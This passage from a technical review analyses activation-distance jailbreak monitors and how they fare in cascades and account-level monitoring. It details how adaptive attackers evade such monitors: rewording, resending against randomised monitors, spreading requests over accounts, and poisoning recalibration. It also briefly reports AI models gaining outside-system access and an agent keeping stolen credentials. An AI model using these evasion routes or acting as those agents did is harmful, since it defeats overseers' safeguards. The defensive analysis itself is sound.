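Derya and Sunar also attacked RTV with full knowledge of its fingerprint, averages and threshold. The better of their two attacks succeeded on 7 of 100 prompts and took 13 times as many search steps as the attack on JBShield. The attacks got past the model's refusals about 95% of the time, so RTV caused nearly all the failures. The model gave a harmful answer to every prompt that passed RTV.

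With only 100 prompts, the true success rate of this attack could plausibly be from about 3% to 14%. A different attack may well do better, because RTV missed 42% of the fluent prompts from PAIR, which were not designed to evade it. Some of those prompts may not have obtained harmful answers, but an attacker who knows about RTV could start from prompts like them.

Derya and Sunar attribute RTV's resistance to a conflict between avoiding refusal and having a harmless fingerprint, which they say require similarities of opposite sign. But ordinary harmless requests do both, since the model answers them and their fingerprints are harmless. So the explanation is incomplete at best, and some of the resistance may come from a weakness in the attack.

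The test also did not include attackers who change the model's internal token vectors directly instead of choosing words. Bailey and colleagues showed that such attackers can defeat Mahalanobis monitors on full activations. A user of a hosted chatbot cannot change those vectors, although a model that accepts images may give an attacker similarly fine control. RTV reads only one direction at each of its three layers, so an attacker with that control could use thousands of other directions. All the tests used a single model, and other models would need their own choice of layers.

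A related monitor supports the idea that reading several layers helps. *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (Liu, He and colleagues) describes Sentinel, which combines probes from several layers and does not measure distance. Attackers with white-box access beat a one-layer version every time, in 13 search steps on average. They beat the full version at most 58% of the time, even with up to 500 steps, though that success rate is still high.

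### Following a prompt's neighbours

Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK), the monitor by Zhang and colleagues, compares each new prompt with 800 harmless and 800 harmful reference prompts. At every layer, it sorts all 1,600 by their distance from the new prompt and records the average rank of the ten nearest harmless ones. If the ten nearest prompts are all harmless, their ranks run from 1 to 10 and the average is 5.5. If 50 harmful prompts are closer than any harmless one, the average is at least 55.5.

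The ranks from all layers form a sequence. Harmless prompts usually have low ranks throughout, while the ranks of jailbreaks tend to rise and fall. In the examples Zhang and colleagues examined, jailbreaks looked most like harmful prompts in the middle layers and moved toward harmless ones later. An isolation forest trained only on the sequences of harmless prompts then flags abnormal sequences. This method repeatedly splits data at random and treats examples that separate quickly as unusual.

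Because MTK uses ranks, it discards the distances. A prompt that is far from all the examples, but slightly closer to the harmless ones, gets the same low ranks as an ordinary prompt. In this respect MTK is more like the contrastive scores of Hua and colleagues than a pure distance monitor, and it could miss a new form of attack for the same reason.

On each of four open models, MTK's average AUROC across ten kinds of jailbreak was between 0.92 and 0.95. Its AUROC on PAIR's fluent prompts was between 0.92 and 0.98. On one model, it caught 95% of GCG attacks at a 5% false positive rate and wrongly flagged only 2% of harmless prompts with alarming words. However, a quarter of the harmless examples in its reference set came from the same collection as those prompts, and some of the harmful examples came from the collection that supplied the requests behind the jailbreaks. When Zhang and colleagues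 varied the sources of the reference set, the average AUROC was 0.88.

MTK's recall fell sharply at stricter thresholds. Against GCG, it was 93% at a false positive rate of 5%, 74% at 1% and 19% at 0.1%. The complete system of Cunningham and colleagues has a false positive rate below 0.1%, so MTK would miss most GCG attacks under a similar limit.

Zhang and colleagues tried three white-box attacks on MTK, each with nine settings. They report an average recall of 85%, which is misleadingly high because it includes six of the 27 tests in which the attack obtained no harmful answers and MTK detected every attempt. A real attacker would not choose those attacks.

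The attack success rate, the share of attempts that both obtain a harmful answer and escape detection, is more informative. Zhang and colleagues estimate that it was at most 19% and averaged about 8%, compared with an average of 74% for adaptive attacks on earlier detectors. They multiplied the share of attempts that obtained a harmful answer by the share that escaped detection, which is correct only if the two outcomes are independent. In one test, 38% of attempts obtained a harmful answer and 48% escaped detection. The product is 18%, but the true success rate could have been anywhere from 0% to 38%, depending on how many attempts did both.

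The attacks may also have been weaker than they could have been. MTK's ranks have no usable gradient, so the attackers had to use approximations. A better approximation eventually defeated Papernot and McDaniel's image detector, and Zhang and colleagues accept that future attacks may defeat MTK.

### Watching the answer as well

RTV and MTK judge a prompt before the model answers, while *TrajGuard* describes a monitor that keeps measuring as the model writes. It relies on the observation that a disguised request can have activations close to those of harmless prompts, but that they move toward those of harmful prompts once the answer becomes specific. This could make evasion harder, because the attacker has to control the activations throughout a useful answer, not just at the end of the prompt.

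For each new token, TrajGuard measures the squared Mahalanobis distance to the average harmless activation and subtracts the distance to the average harmful one. It does this at eight layers and smooths the result over recent tokens. If the score stays above a threshold for three tokens in a row, TrajGuard pauses generation, and a language model judges from the prompt and partial answer whether to stop. In the main tests, this judge was the protected model itself. If it finds nothing harmful, TrajGuard resets the score and the answer continues.

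In tests with twelve known jailbreaks, TrajGuard reduced the average attack success rate from 52–75% to 2–10%, depending on the model. Qwen3Guard, which read only the prompts, did almost as well, at 7–9%. Requests written in cipher were among the hardest for TrajGuard to stop, succeeding 10–19% of the time.

With the distance score alone and no judge, TrajGuard raised the false positive rate on harmless requests by 18.4 percentage points, compared with 1.0 point for the full system. Detection typically came about 18 to 33 tokens into the answer, and about 86 tokens in for one type of jailbreak, so an operator who shows each token immediately would reveal the start of some harmful answers.

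*TrajGuard* reports no test by attackers who knew the monitor's details, and acknowledges that such attackers might evade it. Its success against old jailbreaks is therefore weaker evidence of security than the white-box tests of RTV and MTK. But all three monitors date from April to June 2026, and the people who designed RTV and MTK ran those white-box tests themselves. Azizmalayeri and colleagues' results for images are a reason to expect lower figures in tests by independent attackers.

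### Secrecy

An operator can also try to make the monitor harder to fool by keeping its details secret. Liu and colleagues withheld Sentinel's trained parameters for this reason, and they recommend telling users that such a monitor exists without giving technical details.

How much this helps depends on the attacker's access to the detector. Azizmalayeri and colleagues altered images to fool seven other detectors, then tested those images on ATD. When both kinds of image were altered, ATD's AUROC never fell below 0.865, compared with 0.693 when they attacked ATD directly. They used single-step attacks on the other detectors because such attacks tend to transfer better between networks.

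In that test, the attacker did not have ATD's own network. If a company hosts an open-weight model, only the monitor's settings are secret. For RTV, these are the refusal directions, the two averages and covariance matrices, the choice of layers and positions, and the threshold. An attacker could estimate most of them from public collections of harmless and harmful prompts. RTV's AUROC varied by only about 0.003 when Derya and Sunar drew new reference examples, which suggests that different samples produce very similar monitors. This helps the operator, but it also makes an attacker's imitation more accurate.

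Aremu and colleagues tested a monitor that uses a secret key. It was harder to fool, but it has to change the model's activations as well as measure them.

### Random choices

A monitor can also make random choices, so that an attacker cannot know exactly which test it will apply to a request. The image detector that Carlini and Wagner found hardest to evade did this. But an attacker may be able to try again, as with the random image defences.

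Suppose an operator has ten monitors that read different layers and picks one at random for each request. An attack that fools three of them passes 30% of the time. If the attacker can resend it, it has a 97% chance of passing at least once in ten tries. On average, the operator sees only about two flags before the first success.

Checking every request with all ten monitors would stop this attack. This would take little extra compute, because the model computes the activations at every layer anyway, but it would cause more false alarms unless the operator raised the thresholds. Choosing a monitor at random makes more sense when the operator cannot run all ten. The operator could also assign each account one fixed monitor, so that resending the same request would not help, but an attacker with many accounts could still get around this.

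### Recalibration

Recalibration means re-estimating a monitor's averages, covariances or threshold from new examples. It is often necessary because users' requests change over time. Derya and Sunar recommend it for RTV when this happens, and *TrajGuard* recommends it for specialist fields such as medicine and law.

Recalibration offers much less protection against an attacker who can adapt again. When Derya and Sunar recalibrated JBShield with 10 to 50 examples of each kind of prompt, their attack still succeeded 44% to 64% of the time, and more examples did not consistently help.

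Recalibrating on recent traffic can even weaken a distance monitor if harmful requests get into the reference set. Suppose ordinary activations have mean 0 and variance 1 in some direction, and one kind of harmful request lies 20 standard deviations away. This adds 400 to its squared Mahalanobis distance. If such requests make up 1% of the new reference set, the variance in that direction rises to about 5, and the same kind of request adds only about 79. In the earlier example with 4,096 independent numbers, a request could add about 215 before reaching the threshold, so the recalibrated monitor would usually miss these requests. The operator has to remove harmful requests from the new reference set before recalibrating, which requires some other way of recognizing them.

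## Using distance monitors in layers

None of these measures makes a distance monitor dependable by itself, so operators will usually run one alongside other safeguards. The benefit depends on how they combine the monitors and whether the monitors miss the same requests.

### Ways to combine two monitors

An operator can flag a request if any monitor fires, or only if all of them fire. The operator can also use a cascade, where a monitor that needs little compute checks every request and one that needs more compute checks only the requests the first one flags.

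Suppose that 100 of a million requests are harmful. The first monitor, which uses little compute, has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, so it sends 90 harmful requests and about 50,000 harmless ones to the second monitor. The second monitor uses more compute and has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. If the two make their mistakes independently, the second monitor flags about 86 of the harmful requests it receives and 500 of the harmless ones.

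| Arrangement | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful share of flags | Requests the costly monitor reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap monitor alone | 90 | 49,995 | 0.2% | 0 |
| Costly monitor alone | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 1,000,000 |
| Flag if either fires | 99.5 | 59,494 | 0.2% | 1,000,000 |
| Flag only if both fire | 85.5 | 500 | 14.6% | 1,000,000 |
| Cascade | 85.5 | 500 | 14.6% | 50,085 |

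Harmful requests are so rare here that even the compute-heavy monitor alone raises more than 100 false alarms for each harmful request it catches. The cascade flags the same requests as requiring both monitors to fire, but it runs the compute-heavy monitor on only 5% of the traffic. It misses about 14 harmful requests, compared with 5 for the compute-heavy monitor alone.

If a flag has mild consequences, such as a log entry, it makes sense to flag a request when either monitor fires. An operator who blocks flagged requests will usually need the lower false positive rate of a cascade.

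Adding a monitor under the "either" rule cannot lower recall, so a rise in recall alone doesn't show that the new monitor is worth having. Lowering the old monitor's threshold could also have raised recall. A fair test compares the pair with the old monitor at the same total false positive rate, as Feng and colleagues did when they found that distance improved a guard model.

### When monitors fail together

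The table assumes that the monitors' mistakes are independent, which is often too optimistic. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of harmful requests, and the operator flags a request if either fires. If the misses are independent, together they miss 1% of harmful requests. If they miss the same requests, together they miss 10%, the same as either monitor alone.

Most pairs lie somewhere between these extremes. If $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the shares that each monitor misses and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, then

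$$P(\text{both miss}) = m_1m_2 + \rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

If two monitors each have a 10% miss rate, their joint miss rate is 1% plus 9% times $\rho$, the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the joint miss rate from the uncorrelated 1% to 1.9%, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to 5.5%.

False alarms can coincide too, which weakens a cascade. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, a probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding requests and 6.7% of harmless questions about cybersecurity. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the language model they compared it with, flagged 0.3% and 14.1%. If 1% of harmless traffic concerns cybersecurity and the rest is ordinary coding, both monitors would wrongly flag about 115 harmless requests in a million, even if they err independently within each group. Multiplying their overall false positive rates would predict only 33.

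An adaptive attacker makes two monitors much more likely to fail together, because the attacker searches for a request that passes both. This is true even if the monitors fail independently on a fixed collection of harmful requests. Suppose that 10% of rewordings get past each monitor and 1% get past both. An attacker who tries rewordings at random needs 100 attempts on average and has a 95% chance of success within 300.

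The additional monitor still helps in this example because it raises the average number of attempts from 10 to 100. *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, proposes judging safeguards by such effort. Its hypothetical developer has red-teamers estimate how hard the safeguards are to evade, then uses a quantitative model to estimate the resulting risk. Revealing which monitor fired would make evasion easier, because the attacker could then work on evading the monitors one at a time.

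Monitors that read the same activation are especially likely to share a weakness, because a request that makes that activation look ordinary can get past all of them. A distance monitor is therefore likely to add more protection when combined with a text classifier, or with a monitor that reads the model's answer, than with another monitor on the same layer.

Cunningham and colleagues found some support for combining different types of monitor. They scored about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teamers with a probe and two text classifiers of different sizes. The probe and the larger classifier ranked the exchanges less similarly than the two classifiers did. Averaging the scores of the probe and the larger classifier also stopped more attacks than averaging those of the two classifiers. However, the correlation between scores doesn't directly measure how often two monitors miss the same attack,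 and the experiment did not include a distance monitor.

### A cascade depends on its first filter

A cascade runs its more compute-intensive monitor only on requests that a lighter first monitor flags, so it can never catch more harmful requests than the first monitor does. RTV, for example, missed 42% of PAIR's fluent jailbreaks. If RTV were the first monitor, those jailbreaks would never reach the second, however good it was, and an attacker would have to evade only RTV.

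An operator can use a distance monitor more safely to flag additional requests for a second look. In the earlier example, the cheap monitor missed 10 of the 100 harmful requests. If the operator adds a distance monitor that flags 20% of those 10 and 1% of the harmless requests that the cheap monitor passed, the costly monitor has to read about 9,500 more requests. It catches about 2 more harmful ones and raises about 95 more false alarms.

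If lowering the lower-compute monitor's threshold would catch the same 2 requests with fewer additional checks, the operator doesn't need the distance monitor. The distance monitor is useful for catching harmful requests that the lower-compute monitor scores as clearly harmless, since a modest change of threshold would still miss them.

The operator can also send a random sample of passed requests to the more compute-intensive monitor to estimate how many harmful requests the distance monitor misses, though this catches very few of them. In the example, checking 1% of passed requests adds 9,500 checks per million requests but finds only about one harmful request in every ten million requests.

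Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a failure of this kind in a search of internal transcripts rather than user requests. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for tests in which its models had gained access to real outside systems. It reported three incidents, but the search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then ran a much broader cascade. A simple scan checked 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) to Claude for review. The cascade found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

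Monitors also miss any traffic that isn't routed through them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's classifiers did not run on its human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access through those platforms.

### Cascades in production

Both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published detailed accounts of cascades for large hosted models. Neither cascade measures distance.

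Anthropic's system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, starts with a linear probe on the model's activations. In a trial on real traffic in December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to a text classifier. The final score combines both monitors:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

In the simple cascade above, the monitor that uses more compute can completely override the one that uses less. Here, a very high probe score can outweigh a mildly negative classifier score. For example, if the probe gives 4 and the classifier gives −2, the final score is still positive, at 1.3.

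The table compares the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested in sequence. It shows how much computation each system needed, with the oldest set to 100, and what share of real traffic each system refused.

| System | Computation | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and replies | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 0.036% |
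| Activation probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% |

When two classifiers ran in sequence, the one that screened all the traffic used about 77% of the compute, though it was a third the size of the other. Replacing it with a probe removed almost all of that compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

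A distance monitor would take little compute in the same position. With activations of 4,096 numbers, a full Mahalanobis distance takes about 34 million operations, because the formula multiplies by a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. That is far more than the probe needs for one token, but a monitor that reads only the end of the request computes the distance only once. Accuracy is therefore the main obstacle to using distance as the first filter.

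Google DeepMind's cascade uses two thresholds. A request with a very low probe score passes, and one with a very high score counts as harmful. Only those in between go to a language model, which Kramár and colleagues instructed to judge whether the request would help with a cyberattack. When the probe deferred to Gemini 2.5 Flash about 8% of the time, the combination had a lower error than either alone, at roughly one-fiftieth the cost of using Flash for every request. However, the margins of error were wide, and the error measure weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

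The combination worked because the two monitors had different strengths. The table gives the percentage of requests that each classified wrongly.

| Requests | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks hidden in very long prompts | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| Attacks using publicly known jailbreaks | 2.4 | 8.7 |
| Attacks spread over several messages | 26.3 | 13.5 |
| Harmless questions about cybersecurity | 6.7 | 14.1 |
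| Ordinary coding requests | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Beyond a certain point, deferring to Flash more often raised the error, because Flash began to overturn the probe's correct decisions.

A simpler linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99% of the attacks hidden in very long prompts, which typically ran to hundreds of thousands of tokens. The probe in the table instead averages over stretches of ten tokens and takes the highest result.

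Measuring distance could fill a gap in Google DeepMind's cascade, which defers only when the probe's score is uncertain. A probe can also give a confident but wrong score to a request unlike anything in its training data. If the operator measured each request's distance from that data, the cascade could defer unfamiliar requests whatever their score.

### Asking the model to assess the conversation

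Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe another monitor in use at Anthropic, which relies on a language model's judgement instead of a distance score. After each response, the system adds a short instruction for Claude to assess the conversation. Claude states whether the user may have asked for something harmful, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. It also gives a one-sentence explanation.

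On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. The stronger classifier was a prompted language model, so the 78% measures agreement between two models and doesn't account for harmful conversations that both missed.

Self-assessment adds little computation because the model has already processed the conversation and stored the intermediate results. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report on the method, puts the increase at under 2%. It also reports that recall rose from about 16% with the smallest of four models to 96% with the largest, at the same false positive rate.

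In one experiment in that report, Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the data it used to train self-assessment, and recall for the missing category barely fell. The main reason to use a distance monitor is that it might catch harms nobody has listed, but a capable model seems able to catch some of these by understanding the request. However, the model had presumably read about fraud and cyberattacks in its general training, so the experiment does not show how well self-assessment would recognize a harm that is new to the model.

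O’Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that the model reviewing the exchange is the one that just answered it, so a jailbreak that got the model to help might also get it to report that nothing was wrong. The model's refusal and the monitor are therefore not independent, since a single weakness could defeat both. A separate classifier understands context less well but is not exposed to this problem in the same way.

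Self-assessment reduced the attack success rate only from 79% to 54% when used to block attacks, according to 凤凰网, because attackers could see what triggered a block and try again. Anthropic therefore uses it out of the user's sight. Every night, the system groups the day's flags by organization, and accounts with several high-priority flags go to the safety team. In one case, this led the team to a customer with more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, which Anthropic reported to the authorities.

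### From single requests to accounts

Grouping flags by account can make a weak monitor useful. Suppose a monitor flags 1% of ordinary requests and 10% of an attacker's requests, and the operator reviews any account with at least five flags in 100 requests. If the flags are independent, the operator will review about 98% of attackers and 0.3% of ordinary users.

A distance monitor's flags are far from independent, because its false alarms repeatedly affect the same people. Feng and colleagues' monitor at first flagged nearly all harmless Swahili conversations. With such a monitor, the five-flag rule would select nearly every account that wrote in Swahili, and collecting more requests from each account would make this worse.

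Comparing an account with its own past can avoid some of these mistakes. An accountant's login that suddenly produced attack code would stand out, without the monitor also flagging a chemist who always asks about chemistry. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) gives stolen credentials as an example of misuse that is hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. The account's earlier activations could serve as a reference set. The operator would need enough of them to estimate what is normal, and would still have to allow for people who change jobs or start new projects.

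Current account-level systems mostly rely on language models. Anthropic has described hierarchical summarization, in which a model summarizes each exchange and then summarizes the summaries to reveal patterns of use, which may be harmful even if each exchange looks innocent. The company used this method to look for abuse of a feature that lets Claude operate a computer. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organizations in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

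Attackers can respond by spreading their requests over many accounts. If the attacker in the earlier example sends five requests from each of 20 accounts, each account averages half a flag, and almost none will reach five flags. To detect this, the operator has to look for patterns across accounts. Clio, an Anthropic tool described in Axios' *Anthropic's new weapon to detect abuse* (2024), groups anonymized conversations by topic and gives each group a title and summary. Analysts can then investigate suspicious groups, such as one devoted to misleading fundraising emails.

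### Testing batches of activations

The closest equivalent of a distance monitor for a batch of requests is a two-sample test, which checks whether the new batch and a reference batch could have come from the same source. One simple version measures the distance between the two batches' average activations. To find out how large a distance could arise by chance, the operator pools the batches, splits them at random and measures the distance again, repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. If the real distance is larger than 990 of the random ones, the new batch probably differs from the reference.

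Averaging makes small differences visible. Suppose ordinary activations have a standard deviation of 1 in some direction and harmful requests are shifted by $\delta$ in that direction. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the batch is harmful and the reference set is very large, the batch average lies about

$$z = \varepsilon\,\delta\sqrt{n}$$

standard errors from normal, where $n$ is the number of requests in the batch. A shift of 2 standard deviations would rarely get a single request flagged by a monitor that sums over thousands of directions. But if all 100 requests in a batch have this shift, the average is 20 standard errors from normal.

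Harmless requests quickly dilute the signal. The table shows how large a batch must be for the same shift to move the average by 3 standard errors.

| Harmful share of the batch | Requests needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3 |
| 10% | 225 |
| 1% | 22,500 |
| 0.01% | 225 million |

The last row matches the earlier example of 100 harmful requests in a million, so testing all traffic together would be nearly hopeless. The operator has to choose batches where misuse is likely to be concentrated, such as requests from one account, requests from a group of linked accounts, or requests that came close to another monitor's threshold.

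The calculation also assumes that the operator knows which direction to examine. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* presents a test that finds the informative features of the activations on its own and needs only an attack-free reference set. On a collection of jailbreaks for Llama 3, the test detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests. It also revealed two groups of jailbreaks that differed in almost perpendicular directions. One group wrapped the request in an elaborate setting, while the other asked directly.

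Such a test still detects only a difference, which may be harmless. A public holiday, a popular new app or a school assignment can change the mix of requests as much as an attack can. An operator who tests 10,000 accounts a day at a 1% false positive rate will also get about 100 false alarms daily. Because the test needs a whole batch of requests, the model will answer some harmful ones before the test can raise an alarm.

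### What monitoring costs in privacy

A monitor that scores each request and immediately discards the activation adds little to the information a provider holds, but monitoring across requests requires the provider to store some data. Activations are not a safe substitute for text, because a proof by Nikolaou and colleagues implies that a stored activation can in principle identify the prompt.

With a Mahalanobis monitor, the operator can delete the individual activations after computing their mean and covariance matrix, but a nearest-neighbour monitor requires keeping them. If the reference set comes from real users' requests, the operator would need to protect those stored activations as carefully as the conversations themselves.

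Some companies will not let the provider store their conversations. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which entered a public test in November 2026, keeps conversations in cloud storage that the customer controls and encrypts with its own keys. Pogorelec explains that automated systems check the conversations for patterns and create alerts that contain neither prompts nor responses. Anthropic's staff cannot read the conversations, and the company does not train models on them.

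This protects the customer's data, but it leaves the customer's security team to decide whether an alert is a false alarm. That would be a heavy burden with a distance monitor, because a high score shows only that a request was unusual, and the team would have to work out why.

### Jobs for a distance monitor

A distance monitor is best suited to jobs in which a flag leads to another check. The most immediate use is triage, where the distance monitor sends unusual requests to a stronger monitor even if the probe has passed them. This makes use of its sensitivity to unfamiliar requests, and a false alarm leads to some extra computation instead of a refusal. The distance monitor should only add requests to the set that gets a second check, never remove any, because a low score is weak evidence that a request is harmless.

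Distance monitors also show promise for finding new kinds of misuse, provided that people can review the results. Suppose 100 of a million daily requests are harmful, and reviewers can read 200 requests a day. If they chose requests at random, they would find a harmful one about once every 50 days. If they read the requests with the highest distance scores, and harmful requests were 50 times as common there, they would find about one a day. The monitor would still miss most harmful requests, but even a few could be enough to train a better detector. Hua and colleagues' contrastive monitor, for example, needed only five to ten examples of a new attack to improve dramatically.

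Reviewing the highest-scoring requests works only if harmful requests are more common among them. In several of Ganguly and colleagues' tests, simple distances ranked harmful requests as more normal than harmless ones, so an operator with such a monitor would do better to choose requests at random. Reviewers should therefore also read a random sample and compare how often each set contains misuse.

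A distance monitor can also detect drift, a gradual change in what users ask. Drift matters because every monitor depends on data from an earlier period. In the idealized example with 4,096 independent numbers, the score of a single ordinary request varies by about 91 points, but the average over 10,000 requests varies by only about 0.9, so a rise of 5 points in the daily average would stand out. When the average rises, the operator can check whether the probes still work and whether the reference set needs new examples. Tracking the average is not meant to catch an attacker who sends a few carefully written requests, since these would not noticeably change it.

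A distance monitor is a poor choice as the only defense. At a false positive rate of 1%, it would refuse about 10,000 harmless requests in every million, 20 times as many as Anthropic's production system refuses in total. Setting the threshold to flag far fewer requests would let most attacks through if the monitor performed as MTK did against GCG. The mistaken refusals would also fall mainly on people who write in less common languages or work in specialist fields. An adaptive attacker could keep rewording a request until it looked ordinary.
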